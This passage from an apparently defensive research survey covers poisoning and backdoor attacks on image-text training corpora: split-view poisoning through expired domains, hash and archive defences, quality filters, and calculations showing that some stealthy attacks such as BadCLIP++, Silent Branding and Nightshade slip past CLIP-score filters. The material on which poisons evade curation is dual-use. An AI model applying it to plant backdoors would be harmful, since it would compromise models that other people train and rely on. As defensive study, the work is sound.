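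CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month, LAION-400M at least 10, LAION-2B-en at least 7 and COYO-700M at least 5, according to the paper's table. Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. It is fairly certain from the logs that these were real downloads, because the requests arrived in exactly the same order as the entries in the datasets' indexes, which are randomly ordered. About 77% of the traffic also carried the identifying text built into img2dataset, the most widely used program for downloading such corpora.

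These counts are almost certainly too low. They exclude teams that split a download across several machines, because no single machine meets the 90% condition. They also exclude anyone who downloads only a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetic, and people mostly use the billion-image corpora in this way.

The survey did not include CommonPool. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the hosting platform Hugging Face showing 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. These are downloads of the index and its subsets, and Hugging Face can't track how many people then fetched the images, so the numbers aren't comparable with those from the logging server. They do show continued interest in old indexes two years after the survey.

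### Fingerprints for the images

Checking each downloaded image against a published cryptographic hash is a simple and complete remedy for split-view poisoning. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a different file that matches a given one. If the curators publish the fingerprint of each image, the user's software can compute it again after the download and discard every image that doesn't match. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can then remove images from the corpus but can't add new ones.

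At the time of the survey, only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of these two and found that only one per dataset checked the hashes. LAION-5B had hashes of the image addresses and captions, but these can't be used to detect a replaced image because the attacker changes neither.

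The researchers then wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now have SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks the hashes during download. Gadre and colleagues included a SHA-256 hash for every image in CommonPool and cited the survey as their reason.

LAION also used its hashes to look for child abuse images. It compared them with child protection organizations' lists of hashes of known abuse images and found 2,236 suspect links without opening any pictures.

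The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new security flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those checks. Both points are fair. The weakness is elementary and the fix has been known for decades, but anyone who downloaded LAION-400M in 2022 was still exposed to it.

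### What the check costs

However, websites often change their image files for innocent reasons, such as recompressing them to save bandwidth, resizing them for a new page design or replacing them with sharper versions. If the dog blog saved its Pomsky photograph at a slightly lower quality, no visitor would notice, but the hash would be completely different.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images had changed in CC3M, using copies downloaded in 2018. In 2023 they fetched the same addresses and found 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images still online. Of these, 1.1 million matched their original hashes and the other 1.8 million had changed.

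A user who insists on matching hashes therefore keeps a third of the original corpus. Of the missing images, 0.4 million are no longer available, whether or not the user checks hashes. The hash check discards 62% of the images that are still available. Almost all of the discarded images must be harmless, so 62% is roughly the check's clean removal rate, the fraction of clean pairs that a defence discards. In return, the check blocks every replaced image, including those at the 34,000 or so addresses on expired domains. It discards about 50 images for each of those addresses.

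CC3M had five years to change, so a corpus with more recent hashes should lose fewer images to the check. But the loss is large enough that LAION made the check optional. Carlini and colleagues write that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. LAION writes that its hashes allow only previously checked images to enter a training set, but this is true only for users who turn the check on.

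Perceptual hashes are fingerprints computed from the visible content of an image, so a resized or recompressed copy gives the same or nearly the same hash. COYO-700M includes them. Checking against perceptual hashes would keep most of the 1.8 million changed images in CC3M, if the changes are as slight as they seem, and can catch a domain that now serves advertisements. But their tolerance for small changes also weakens them as a defence. An attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the one in the index, and several studies cited by Carlini and colleagues have fooled such hashes in this way. A trigger can also be a small patch in the corner of an otherwise unchanged image, a difference that perceptual hashes are designed to ignore.

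Checking an image's domain could discard fewer images than checking the file itself. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes a policy that blocks scripts from newly registered domains and could be adapted to domains that expired and were then bought by someone else. For an image index, such a rule would reject any address whose domain was re-registered after the curators visited it. In CC3M, rejecting domains that had expired by August 2022 would have removed at most about 1% of the images. The rule would miss images that a hacker replaced on a site that never changed hands, and it would wrongly reject sites whose owners had renewed late. It still seems a reasonable compromise for a user who can't accept losing most of the corpus.

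### Storing the images

The gap disappears if the maintainers keep the images and distribute the files themselves. Copyright, privacy and storage costs prevent this for most web corpora, but some collections avoid the copyright problem. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) built *Public Domain 12M* from 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or carry an equivalent licence. They collected 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature-observation site iNaturalist, selected the best and put copies under their own control.

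Users of this corpus would still receive the original file if a museum later let its domain lapse. No images are lost to recompression either, so everyone trains on the same pictures and can compare results. If a user reports a problem with an image, it is hidden until someone reviews it, and the maintainers replace it with a similar one if necessary. Each image has a public record of such changes. Users depend on one organization instead of thousands of unknown domain owners, but that organization could still make mistakes or suffer a break-in.

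The main drawback of public-domain and openly licensed collections is their small size. Public Domain 12M is as large as CC12M, but only about one five-hundredth the size of LAION-5B. The largest openly licensed collections that Meyer and colleagues list have 70 to 100 million images. Public-domain pictures are also older on average and mostly from Western countries, so they are a poor substitute for the modern web in many uses.

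### Poison that was there from the start

Hashes and archives both preserve what the curators downloaded, including any poisoned examples. If an attacker had put a picture of a dog captioned "a teapot" on his own site before the crawl, the image would match its hash, and the archive would distribute it to every user.

A hash can only reveal changes made to an image after the hash was computed. LAION assembled its index in the summer of 2022 but computed the image hashes in early 2023, after learning of the survey, so any picture that somebody replaced in the months between would have received a valid hash. CommonPool has a similar weakness. Some of its URLs come from 2014 web crawls, but the curators computed its hashes from the images they downloaded years later.

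Waiting before copying data helps when a community moderates the source. Carlini and colleagues studied this with the text of Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots many language models use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot can remain in it permanently. The researchers estimated that a well-timed attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, ignoring editing limits that would prevent a large-scale attempt. If Wikipedia held each snapshot back for a day and then applied its moderators' corrections, about 90% of bad edits would be gone, compared with 50% after five minutes. For the same reason, Meyer and colleagues waited two weeks before copying newly listed images from Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist.

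The open web has no moderators who could remove poisoned content before it is collected. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users might accept an image-text pair only if it appears on many different websites. Poisoning would then be more expensive because an attacker would have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude pictures that appear on only one site, probably including most personal photographs.

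## Choosing a quality filter: what curation removes and what it gains

Even if every image arrives intact, curators must decide which pairs belong in the corpus. Most leave this to quality filters, which keep the pairs expected to train a better model. A good filter can add several percentage points of accuracy without extra training. But filters select for quite different properties, and each discards some pairs that a curator might have wanted.

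### One training recipe, many corpora

The DataComp benchmark makes corpora easier to compare by keeping the training the same and varying only the data. Gadre and colleagues give participants CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Participants with less computing power can use a random subset of 12.8 million, 128 million or 1.28 billion pairs. They choose which pairs to keep, and a standard program trains a CLIP model on them and tests it on 38 classification and retrieval tasks. At the largest scale, the model always trains on 12.8 billion examples, so it makes two passes over a subset of 6.4 billion pairs and four over a subset of 3.2 billion.

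A ViT-L/14 model trained on DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion pairs that the best filter kept at that scale, classified 79.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With the same model and training length, OpenAI's private corpus gave 75.5%, LAION-2B 73.1% and LAION-400M 72.8%. The unfiltered pool gave 72.3%, slightly less than the two LAION corpora. Each pair in DataComp-1B, including any poisoned pair that passed the filter, appears about nine times during training.

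Gadre and colleagues tested more filters at the smaller scales. These are their results on the pool of 128 million pairs, where all the models are much weaker.

| Filter | Property it selects for | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average score, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 128 million | 17.6% | 0.258 |
| Basic rules | English caption, adequate length and image size | 30 million | 22.6% | 0.285 |
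| LAION-2B's filter | English caption, CLIP score above 0.28 | 13 million | 23.0% | 0.292 |
| Text-based | caption names something in ImageNet | 31 million | 25.5% | 0.307 |
| Image-based | image resembles ImageNet photographs | 29 million | 26.8% | 0.312 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | image and caption agree | 38 million | 27.3% | 0.328 |
| Image-based and CLIP score | both of these | 14 million | 29.7% | 0.328 |

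The image-based half of the last filter, which produced DataComp-1B, sorts the images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP vectors and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training photographs. ImageNet accuracy therefore overstates the filter's overall benefit, because the selected training data resembles the test. In the table, adding the image-based half raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points but leaves the average over 38 tasks unchanged. At the largest scale the average does rise, from 0.650 to 0.663, so the filter is still better overall.

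### Basic rules and CLIP scores

The basic rules require an English caption of more than two words and more than five characters, and an image whose shorter side exceeds 200 pixels and whose longer side is less than three times the shorter. The Pomsky photograph passes easily, with an eleven-word caption and nearly square dimensions. These rules discard over three quarters of the pool, probably in large part because only about a third of CommonPool's captions are in English. The rules don't test whether a caption is related to its image.

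A CLIP-score filter selects pairs whose image and caption agree, and Gadre and colleagues got the best results by keeping roughly the top 30% of pairs. When they picked pairs at random, larger subsets were always better, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter keeps, not from the smaller dataset.

The score can also be high for uninformative captions, because CLIP models read text inside images well. A banner with the words "summer sale" can score highly with the caption "summer sale", although the caption describes nothing else in the picture. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, address this by computing the score on a mirror image. OpenAI trained its CLIP models without mirrored images, so they read reversed lettering poorly but still recognize a reversed dog.

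Numbers in captions can also distort the filter's scores. *Devil in the Number* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a caption with the wrong model number for a phone scored higher than the correct caption, and a correct caption without any number scored lowest. However, deleting numbers and bracketed text before scoring made little difference to the trained models. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly when the filter kept 30% of the pairs and rose slightly when it kept 40%. These results are weak evidence because the tests were run at DataComp's smallest scale, where every model scored about 5%.

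What counts as quality also depends on what the model is for. Yu and colleagues noticed that models trained on CLIP-filtered data were bad at recognizing digits, and suspected that the filter was discarding pictures of them. They searched the whole pool for such pictures and put 1.6 million pairs back. Accuracy on two digit-recognition tests rose from 12% to 30%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by about one point.

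A single score for the whole pair can also hide a wrong detail. If the dog's caption mentioned blue flowers instead of orange ones, most of it would still fit the image. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) addresses this by first keeping the top 70% of pairs by CLIP score. It then swaps individual phrases in the captions, measures how much the score changes, and keeps the most sensitive pairs, leaving half of the original corpus. This second step selects for captions whose details match the image.

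### Matching and balancing concepts

A curator can also filter without a trained model. OpenAI described its method for CLIP's corpus in only a few sentences, and *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tries to reconstruct it. The resulting method, MetaCLIP, uses only the captions. It first selects captions that mention a known concept, then selects among them for an even spread of concepts.

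The list of concepts has about 500,000 entries, taken from English Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. MetaCLIP keeps a pair only if its caption contains at least one entry, which about half of the English captions do. This removes many date strings and file names without a special rule for each. Such rules can also remove useful captions. Xu and colleagues point out that a minimum of five characters would reject the caption "dog".

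After matching, a few entries dominate. In a pool of 1.6 billion pairs, "photo" had 54 million matches, and 16,000 entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches, while 114,000 entries had none. MetaCLIP therefore thins out the common entries. If entry *i* has *n*ᵢ matches and the limit is *t*, the entry selects each of its pairs with probability *t*/*n*ᵢ, or with certainty if *n*ᵢ is at most *t*. A pair stays in the corpus if any of its entries selects it, so its chance of staying is

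*P* = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − min(1, *t*/*n*ᵢ)).

With a limit of 20,000, a pair whose caption matches only "photo" has a one in 2,700 chance of being kept. If the dog's caption matched an entry for "Pomsky" with 3,000 matches, the pair would certainly be kept, however common the caption's other words were.

To measure the gain, Xu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on corpora of 400 million pairs. Unfiltered English pairs gave an ImageNet accuracy of 57.4%, which matching raised to 60.8% and balancing then raised to 65.5%. OpenAI's corpus gave 63.4% and LAION-400M gave 60.0%. With 2.5 billion pairs and a limit of 170,000, a ViT-L model reached 79.2%, the same accuracy as DataComp-1B gave with the same amount of training.

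That tie helps a curator who has to justify every step, because anyone can inspect MetaCLIP's word list and limit. Xu and colleagues criticize CLIP-score filters as black boxes whose biases the user can't control. The drawback of MetaCLIP is that it doesn't use the image, so it counts a picture of a dog captioned "a teapot" as a teapot.

The original method also discards everything that isn't in English. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends it to more than 300 languages, with a separate concept list for each. A single limit would suit large languages but distort small ones, so *MetaCLIP 2* instead fixes the share of matches that come from rare concepts. That share is 6% in English, and every other language gets the limit that produces the same share. In their slides, Chuang, Li and colleagues describe a corpus of 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English.

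The added languages helped English as well, but only in a large enough model. With ViT-H/14, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.5% for the English corpus to 81.3% for the worldwide one. The smaller ViT-L/14 did worse in English when it trained on all the languages. Chuang and colleagues also lengthened the training in proportion to the added data, so the worldwide corpus takes more compute to train on.

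### Removing duplicates

Web corpora contain many copies of the same pictures, and deduplication selects for variety. Yu and colleagues deduplicated in two steps. The first removed an image-text pair only if its image was a near-copy of another pair's image and the two texts were identical, so all ten copies of a stock photograph with ten different captions remained.

The second step, semantic deduplication, also catches different pictures of nearly the same thing. It sorts the images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors, compares all the images within each cluster, and groups those whose similarity exceeds a set threshold. It keeps only the image with the highest CLIP score in each group.

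In tests by Yu and colleagues on the 128-million-pair pool, semantic deduplication raised the average score over 38 tasks from 0.353 to 0.359. The gain is small but probably real, since they trained at least ten models for each setting and the scores typically varied by about 0.003. Many papers on filtering report a single run, and a difference of 0.005 between two such runs could easily be chance.

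### Learned filters and the data behind them

A CLIP model can act as a filter, but a stronger one isn't reliably a better filter. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) compared many models as filters in *Data Filtering Networks* and found that a model's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict how good a corpus it would select. One model was about as good a filter as OpenAI's although its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower. Yu and colleagues also filtered with a much stronger model than OpenAI's and got no better results.

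The quality of the filter's own training data matters much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from CC12M, which they treated as clean, and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. They trained a filter on each mixture, used it to filter DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, and trained a new model on the result. As the share of unfiltered data grew, the filters' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters collapsed much sooner. When even a small portion of a filter's training data was unfiltered, the corpus it selected was only slightly better than the unfiltered pool.

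Fang and colleagues write that the unfiltered data "poisoned" the clean pool, but they mean ordinary low-quality web pairs that nobody planted. Their experiment shows that a filter's own accuracy is a bad warning sign, because a filter can lose most of its value while its accuracy barely moves. It doesn't show that an attacker could ruin a filter with a handful of pairs, since even a small portion of 10 million pairs is far more than the few hundred behind a typical backdoor.

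For their best filter, Fang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, starting from OpenAI's weights. They then fine-tuned it on three smaller labelled collections, including ImageNet. The filter keeps pairs whose image and text agree by the standard of this verified data. Keeping the top 15% of CommonPool gave DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 model trained on it reached 81.4% on ImageNet, about two points more than with DataComp-1B. Applying the same filter to a pool of 42 billion pairs gave DFN-5B. A larger ViT-H/14 model trained on that set reached 84.4%, with about three times as much training.

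These are the highest accuracies among the corpora described here, but the 357 million verified pairs used to train the filter are private, so users of DFN-2B can inspect the pairs it kept but not its training data. Fang and colleagues say that good filters can also be trained on public data alone.

A newer learned filter does not need a large verified corpus. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a classifier trained on synthetic examples of good and bad pairs. In the paper's tests on DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, the top quarter of pairs as ranked by the classifier, combined with the pairs chosen by Fang and colleagues' method, gave the best average score. The combination did better than either filter alone, which suggests that each was discarding some useful pairs.

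### Rewriting the captions

Filters discard a good photograph if its caption is useless. A curator can instead use a vision-language model, which takes images as input and outputs text, to write a new caption. This favors detailed descriptions of what is visible and keeps images that a CLIP-score filter would drop.

The gains are largest in search. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports that models trained on rewritten captions outperformed models trained on the same amount of Fang and colleagues' filtered data by 8.6 points on the COCO image-search test and 11.7 points on the Flickr30K test. This makes sense because search depends on details that alt-text often leaves out.

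Generated captions are often too generic. "A dog in a field" is true of thousands of pictures and teaches the model little about any of them. *TuringViT* (2026) first removes low-quality images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B by fixed rules, then generates captions and scores each one against a pool of other images and captions. A caption that would fit many of the other images gets a poor score, even if it is correct.

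Rewriting captions also deletes whatever an attacker wrote in them, but not what the attacker put in the images. Any errors the captioning model makes repeatedly will spread through the whole corpus.

### Whom and what a CLIP filter leaves out

An accuracy score does not show whose pictures the filter discarded. Hong and colleagues applied the standard CLIP-score filter to the 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool and compared the pairs before and after filtering. The filter keeps 30% of pairs overall, so any group with a pass rate below 30% makes up a smaller share of the filtered dataset than of the original.

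English captions passed the filter 48% of the time, so English grew from 35.5% of the captions to about 57%. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains passed less often than those from Western ones, and some of the gap remained when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed much less often than captions with other identity terms.

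Hong and colleagues ran a commercial face-analysis service on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces the service labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. The filter was especially likely to remove older women and younger men. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because groups that were already scarce in the pool became scarcer.

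These labels are software guesses, which are wrong more often for some groups than for others. The audit also can't show that CLIP is the cause. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt-text, and even a perfectly fair filter would then favour that group. Either way, anyone who trains a model on the filtered corpus gets the same imbalance.

Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate, about 20 percentage points above the next category. Their captions are accurate because the companies need customers to find the pictures. Many of these pictures are for sale, so the filter raises the share of material that may need a licence.

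Hong and colleagues also checked how well CommonPool's safety filters had worked. They took about 400,000 pairs that had passed the filters and looked up their source websites in Cloudflare's classification. Of these pairs, 4,104 (1.03%) came from sites labelled unsafe for work, a category that covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. At that rate, the full CommonPool would contain about 130 million such pairs.

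The label applies to the whole website, and a pornographic site can host a harmless picture. The researchers read the texts of these pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit. They regard their totals as lower bounds, since they examined only English text, didn't look at the images, and ignored explicit material on sites with other labels. The CLIP filter later kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs, close to its usual pass rate, so it is no substitute for a safety filter. It did remove all but 11 of the 211 explicit texts, perhaps because many were strings of search keywords that didn't describe the picture.

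### How strict to be

Filtering by plain CLIP score is still a strong baseline. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) calls it very strong after failing to beat it with a new method. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent, Claude Code, writes filters for DataComp by itself, trains a model on each selection and revises the filter after seeing the model's score. The baseline to beat is again the top 30% by CLIP score. The CLIP score remains a sensible place to start for a curator without the means to train a filter, but stopping there is a poor choice for any corpus meant to cover the whole world.

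Published scores are getting harder to compare because less of DataComp's fixed pool can still be downloaded. Yu and colleagues could download 94% of the 128-million-pair pool in 2023, while the 2025 work on synthetic training data got 78% and reran the competing filters on that subset. For the smallest pool, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports obtaining 11.49 million of 12.8 million pairs, and the study of AI agents, from the same month, only 8.77 million. Two filters tested on such different subsets may score differently for reasons unrelated to the filters.

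How strict a filter should be also depends on the size of the model and the length of training. In DataComp, the best filter beat no filter on ImageNet by 17 points with 1.28 billion pairs and by 7 points with 12.8 billion, although part of that drop arises because stronger models have less room to improve. For text, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered web pages than on any of five filtered versions. They tested this with small samples of the web and acknowledge that somebody could construct harmful data. Their case for dropping filters rests partly on having found little such data in Common Crawl.

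## Working out what a quality filter does to the poisoned share

Curators choose quality filters to improve the accuracy of the resulting model, but a filter that does so can still increase the poisoned share. This happens when the fraction of poisoned pairs it removes (its poison recall) is smaller than the fraction of clean pairs it removes (its clean removal rate).

### The odds rule

Take a corpus of *P* poisoned and *C* clean pairs, and a filter with poison recall *R* and clean removal rate *F*. The filter keeps *P*(1 − *R*) poisoned pairs and *C*(1 − *F*) clean ones, so the odds that a kept pair is poisoned are

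new odds = (*P* / *C*) × (1 − *R*) / (1 − *F*).

*P*/*C* is the odds before filtering, so the filter multiplies the odds by (1 − *R*)/(1 − *F*). This factor is below 1 only if *R* is greater than *F*. For example, a filter that removes 60% of the poison and 80% of the clean pairs doubles the odds.

When poison is rare, the odds and the share are nearly equal. A poisoned share of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, gives odds of 1 to 9,999. The two differ noticeably only at large shares, such as 25%, where the odds are 1 to 3.

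No filter can increase the number of poisoned pairs, because *P*(1 − *R*) is never more than *P*. But a filter can reduce their number and still increase their share.

Curators know *F* quite precisely, since nearly all the pairs they remove are clean. They can measure *R* only on a corpus with labelled poison. If they apply several filters in a row, the factors multiply. But they have to measure each filter's recall on the pairs that passed the earlier filters, because poison that passes one CLIP-score filter will probably pass a similar one.

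### CLIP-score filtering against 19 attacks

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a CLIP-score filter in *TraceGuard*. Their preprint is mainly about a new detector, which they compared with this filter and other methods. They reproduced 19 attack configurations. Eight target models that match images with texts, nine target vision-language models during fine-tuning, and two come from research on image-only training. The team ran the filters on each poisoned corpus and counted what the filters removed. They then trained models on the filtered corpora and compared them with models trained without any defence.

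Ten of the results are listed below, with the odds calculated from the two measured rates. BadCLIP uses an optimized visual trigger with natural captions, and BadCLIP++ is its stealthier successor. Text-Guided Backdoor uses an ordinary word as the trigger. In the C² attack, the trigger is a concept that already occurs in the images. Shadowcast and MP-Nav teach a model to confuse two concepts through image-text pairs that each look plausible.

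| Attack | Poison recall | Clean removal rate | Odds of poison | Fall in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 4.82% | down to zero | 100.0 |
| MM-Poison, aimed at search | 99.68% | 4.74% | down about 300-fold | 18.7 |
| BadCLIP | 97.73% | 3.60% | down about 42-fold | 69.5 |
| Patch backdoor | 97.40% | 4.55% | down about 37-fold | 37.5 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.67% | 4.12% | down about 15-fold | 46.1 |
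| BadCLIP++ | 26.33% | 4.94% | down about 22% | 4.6 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.11% | 4.82% | down about 5% | 47.7 |
| C² attack | 1.08% | 5.07% | up about 4% | 2.0 |
| Shadowcast (fine-tuning) | 0% | 5.18% | up about 5% | 0.2 |
| MP-Nav (fine-tuning) | 0% | 5.09% | up about 5% | 12.7 |

The filter removed more than 93% of the poisoned pairs in six of the 19 configurations and less than 27% in the other thirteen, so the average of 36.54% is a poor summary. Among those thirteen, the odds that a remaining pair was poisoned rose slightly in three and fell by between 2% and 22% in ten. Of 300 poisoned pairs, the filter would leave about 8 if they came from the patch backdoor and about 221 if they came from BadCLIP++.

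The usual patch backdoor and targeted poisoning attacks pair an image with a false caption, and a CLIP score measures that kind of mismatch. Stealthier attacks avoid the mismatch by keeping each pair plausible. The odds factor should hold for much smaller poisoned shares than those in the experiments, because a CLIP-score filter with a fixed cut-off scores each pair separately, however many others are poisoned.

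The C² result is weak evidence about web corpora. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes the attack, which assigns the attacker's label to images containing a certain concept and leaves the images themselves unaltered. A wrong label should lower the CLIP score, so a recall of 1.08% is surprising. Li and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and CLIP scores may be unreliable on images that small. The paper's threat model also gives the attacker control of the training process, which someone who only plants web pages does not have.

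The figure for BadCLIP is doubtful too. In another experiment in the same preprint, Li and colleagues set a CLIP-score threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs but only 2% of BadCLIP's poison. At those rates, the odds that a remaining pair is poisoned would rise by 3% instead of falling 42-fold. It is hard to see how both results can be right. The second experiment covered five attacks that succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time without a defence, and the threshold caught at most 13% of the poison from any of them.

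### Recall and the trained model

Removing most of the poisoned pairs didn't always stop the attack. The filter removed 93.67% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisoned pairs, but attack success fell by only 46 points. In a separate control, removing every poisoned pair reduced success from 81% to under 2%, so the few pairs left after filtering can evidently account for much of the attack's success.

Attack success sometimes fell even when the filter removed hardly any poison. With MP-Nav it removed none, and success still fell by 13 points. Removing randomly chosen clean examples from the same corpus also lowered attack success, from 94% to 76% in a single training run, so the fall probably wasn't caused by finding poison. The 48-point fall for Text-Guided Backdoor is also hard to interpret, because that attack's success varies widely between runs of the same experiment.

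The strangest result was for PoisonedEncoder, one of the image-only attacks. The CLIP-score filter removed only 18% of its poisoned images, yet its success rate fell from 100% to zero. Perhaps the attack had barely enough poisoned images to work, but other selections of data in the preprint left its success rate at 100%. A curator who knows the poisoned share still has to test the trained model to find out whether an attack succeeds.

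### Poison with an accurate caption

Most quality filters score each pair on its own. Fang and colleagues chose this restriction for their filters because separate scores are easy to compute in parallel for huge pools. But such a filter can't detect when hundreds of individually plausible pairs all push the model in the same direction.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of poison in *Silent Branding Attack*. They blended a company logo into existing pictures, for example on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. Image generators fine-tuned on these pictures then added the logo when the prompt didn't mention it.

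The change moved the CLIP score between image and caption by only 0.008. The Pomsky photograph's score would fall from 0.43 to about 0.42 at worst. With a cut-off of 0.28, a shift this small affects only pairs that score just above the cut-off. Jang and colleagues conclude that CLIP filtering is easy to bypass, although they base this on the scores and not on a filtering run. If the altered pictures score like clean ones, a filter that removes 70% of the clean pairs also removes about 70% of the poisoned pairs, so the number of poisoned pairs falls but their share of the dataset stays about the same.

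Closer inspection didn't help much either. When Jang and colleagues mixed 25 altered pictures with 25 originals, people rarely noticed the manipulation. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rejected the altered pictures about as often as the originals, but it could detect the repeated logo when shown several pictures at once and asked about the whole set.

This attack is a bigger threat to small fine-tuning datasets than to web corpora, because it needs very large poisoned shares. With a quarter of the training pictures altered, the logo appeared in 10.5% of the generated images for one dataset and 14.25% for another. With all of them altered, it appeared in 45% and about 40%. Tying the logo to a particular word took a much smaller poisoned share. When 5% of the pictures were altered, all of them showing backpacks, the logo appeared in 48.5% of the images generated from backpack prompts.

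Nightshade is also designed to avoid obvious mismatches between image and text. Shan and colleagues write that standard curation can catch plainly mislabelled pairs because the image and text disagree, and they explicitly aimed for their improved method to evade both human and automated checks.

Writing inside a picture can also help a pair pass the filter. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) tested LAION images by removing the visible writing and scoring them again. The scores depended strongly on that writing, although some pairs scored higher without it. Poisoned pairs could pass a filter for the same irrelevant reason, but how often they do is unknown.

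### What a strict filter could do

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the CLIP-score filter removed about 5% of the clean pairs. Curators use much stricter filters. The standard DataComp baseline removes about 70% of all pairs, and LAION-5B's filter removed about 90%.

No experiment has measured how a stricter filter changes the poisoned share, so the figures here are calculated. In a pool of 12.8 million pairs, 1,280 poisoned pairs make up 0.01%. If a filter keeps 30% of the pool, or 3.84 million pairs, and every poisoned pair passes, the poisoned share rises to 0.033% while the count stays at 1,280.

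If the filter instead removes 70% of the poison, 384 poisoned pairs remain and the share is unchanged. To cut the share to a tenth of its original value, the filter has to remove 97% of the poison, which leaves about 38 pairs.

A stricter cut-off on the same score removes everything that a milder one removes, so the results measured at the milder cut-off set a minimum for how many poisoned pairs the stricter one removes. If the scores were distributed as in the preprint's tests, the stricter cut-off would remove at least 97.4% of the patch-backdoor pairs, leaving at most 33 pairs and a poisoned share below 0.001%. For BadCLIP++, the same reasoning shows only that at least 26% of the poisoned pairs would be removed. The odds that a remaining pair is poisoned could rise as much as 2.5-fold or fall to zero, depending on how the poisoned pairs score above the milder cut-off.

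A larger share can matter even if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs. In DataComp, a model makes more passes over a smaller corpus. With 12.8 million training examples, counting repeats, it would make one pass over the unfiltered pool and train on 1,280 poisoned examples. On the filtered pool, it would make 3.3 passes and train on about 4,300. If repeated exposure strengthens a backdoor, a filter that misses the poison could make the attack stronger. A curator can avoid this by shortening the training along with the corpus, though the model would lose some accuracy. This effect of filtering remains untested.

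The clean removal rate also varies within a corpus, so a single factor for the whole corpus would hide differences between its parts. In the audit of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues, 48% of the pairs with English captions passed the CLIP-score filter, compared with 30% of all pairs, which implies that only about 20% of the other pairs passed. If the filter removed none of the poisoned pairs, the odds that a pair is poisoned would increase roughly twofold among pairs with English captions and fivefold among the rest.

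### What other curation steps should remove

There appear to be no published recall figures for deduplication, concept balancing, safety filtering or caption rewriting on image-text poison, so the likely effects of these methods have to be inferred from how they work.

Deduplication should work best against targeted poisoning, which repeats the same image. A rule that also compares captions would keep copies whose captions differ, but semantic deduplication should leave only one copy of the image. If the corpus also contains a copy with an accurate caption, semantic deduplication will probably keep that one, because its CLIP score is likely to be the highest. Altered copies might still go undetected.

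Deduplication should do little against a backdoor, because the trigger appears on many different pictures. A small patch hardly changes what a picture shows, so a picture of a dog with the patch will usually be grouped with other dog pictures, not with a picture of a boat with the patch. Deduplication also removes clean copies, which increases the share of any poison it misses.

The effect of concept balancing, as in MetaCLIP, depends on how common the words in the poisoned captions are. Suppose an attacker plants 300 pairs whose captions match only one entry in the word list, which has a million matches in total. With a limit of 20,000 matches per entry, each pair has a 2% chance of staying, so about six would remain. If the whole corpus shrinks from 1.6 billion to 400 million pairs, the poisoned share falls to 0.02/0.25, or 8%, of its previous value.

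But if the poisoned captions match an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches, all 300 pairs stay and the odds quadruple. Balancing should therefore protect common words better than rare ones. It doesn't change the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs for any one word, since both are equally likely to be removed, and that ratio seems to be what matters for attacks on image generators.

The safety filters that Gadre and colleagues applied to CommonPool removed around 19% of the pairs. If none of the poisoned pairs were offensive enough to be removed, the filters would multiply the poisoned share by about 1.23.

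One of the simulated attacks on LAION-400M is an exception because it used pairs that the index had tagged as unsafe. Dropping all tagged pairs would remove every poisoned pair. Recomputing the tags from the downloaded images is usually safer, but here it might leave the poisoned pairs in the dataset because the replacement images are harmless.

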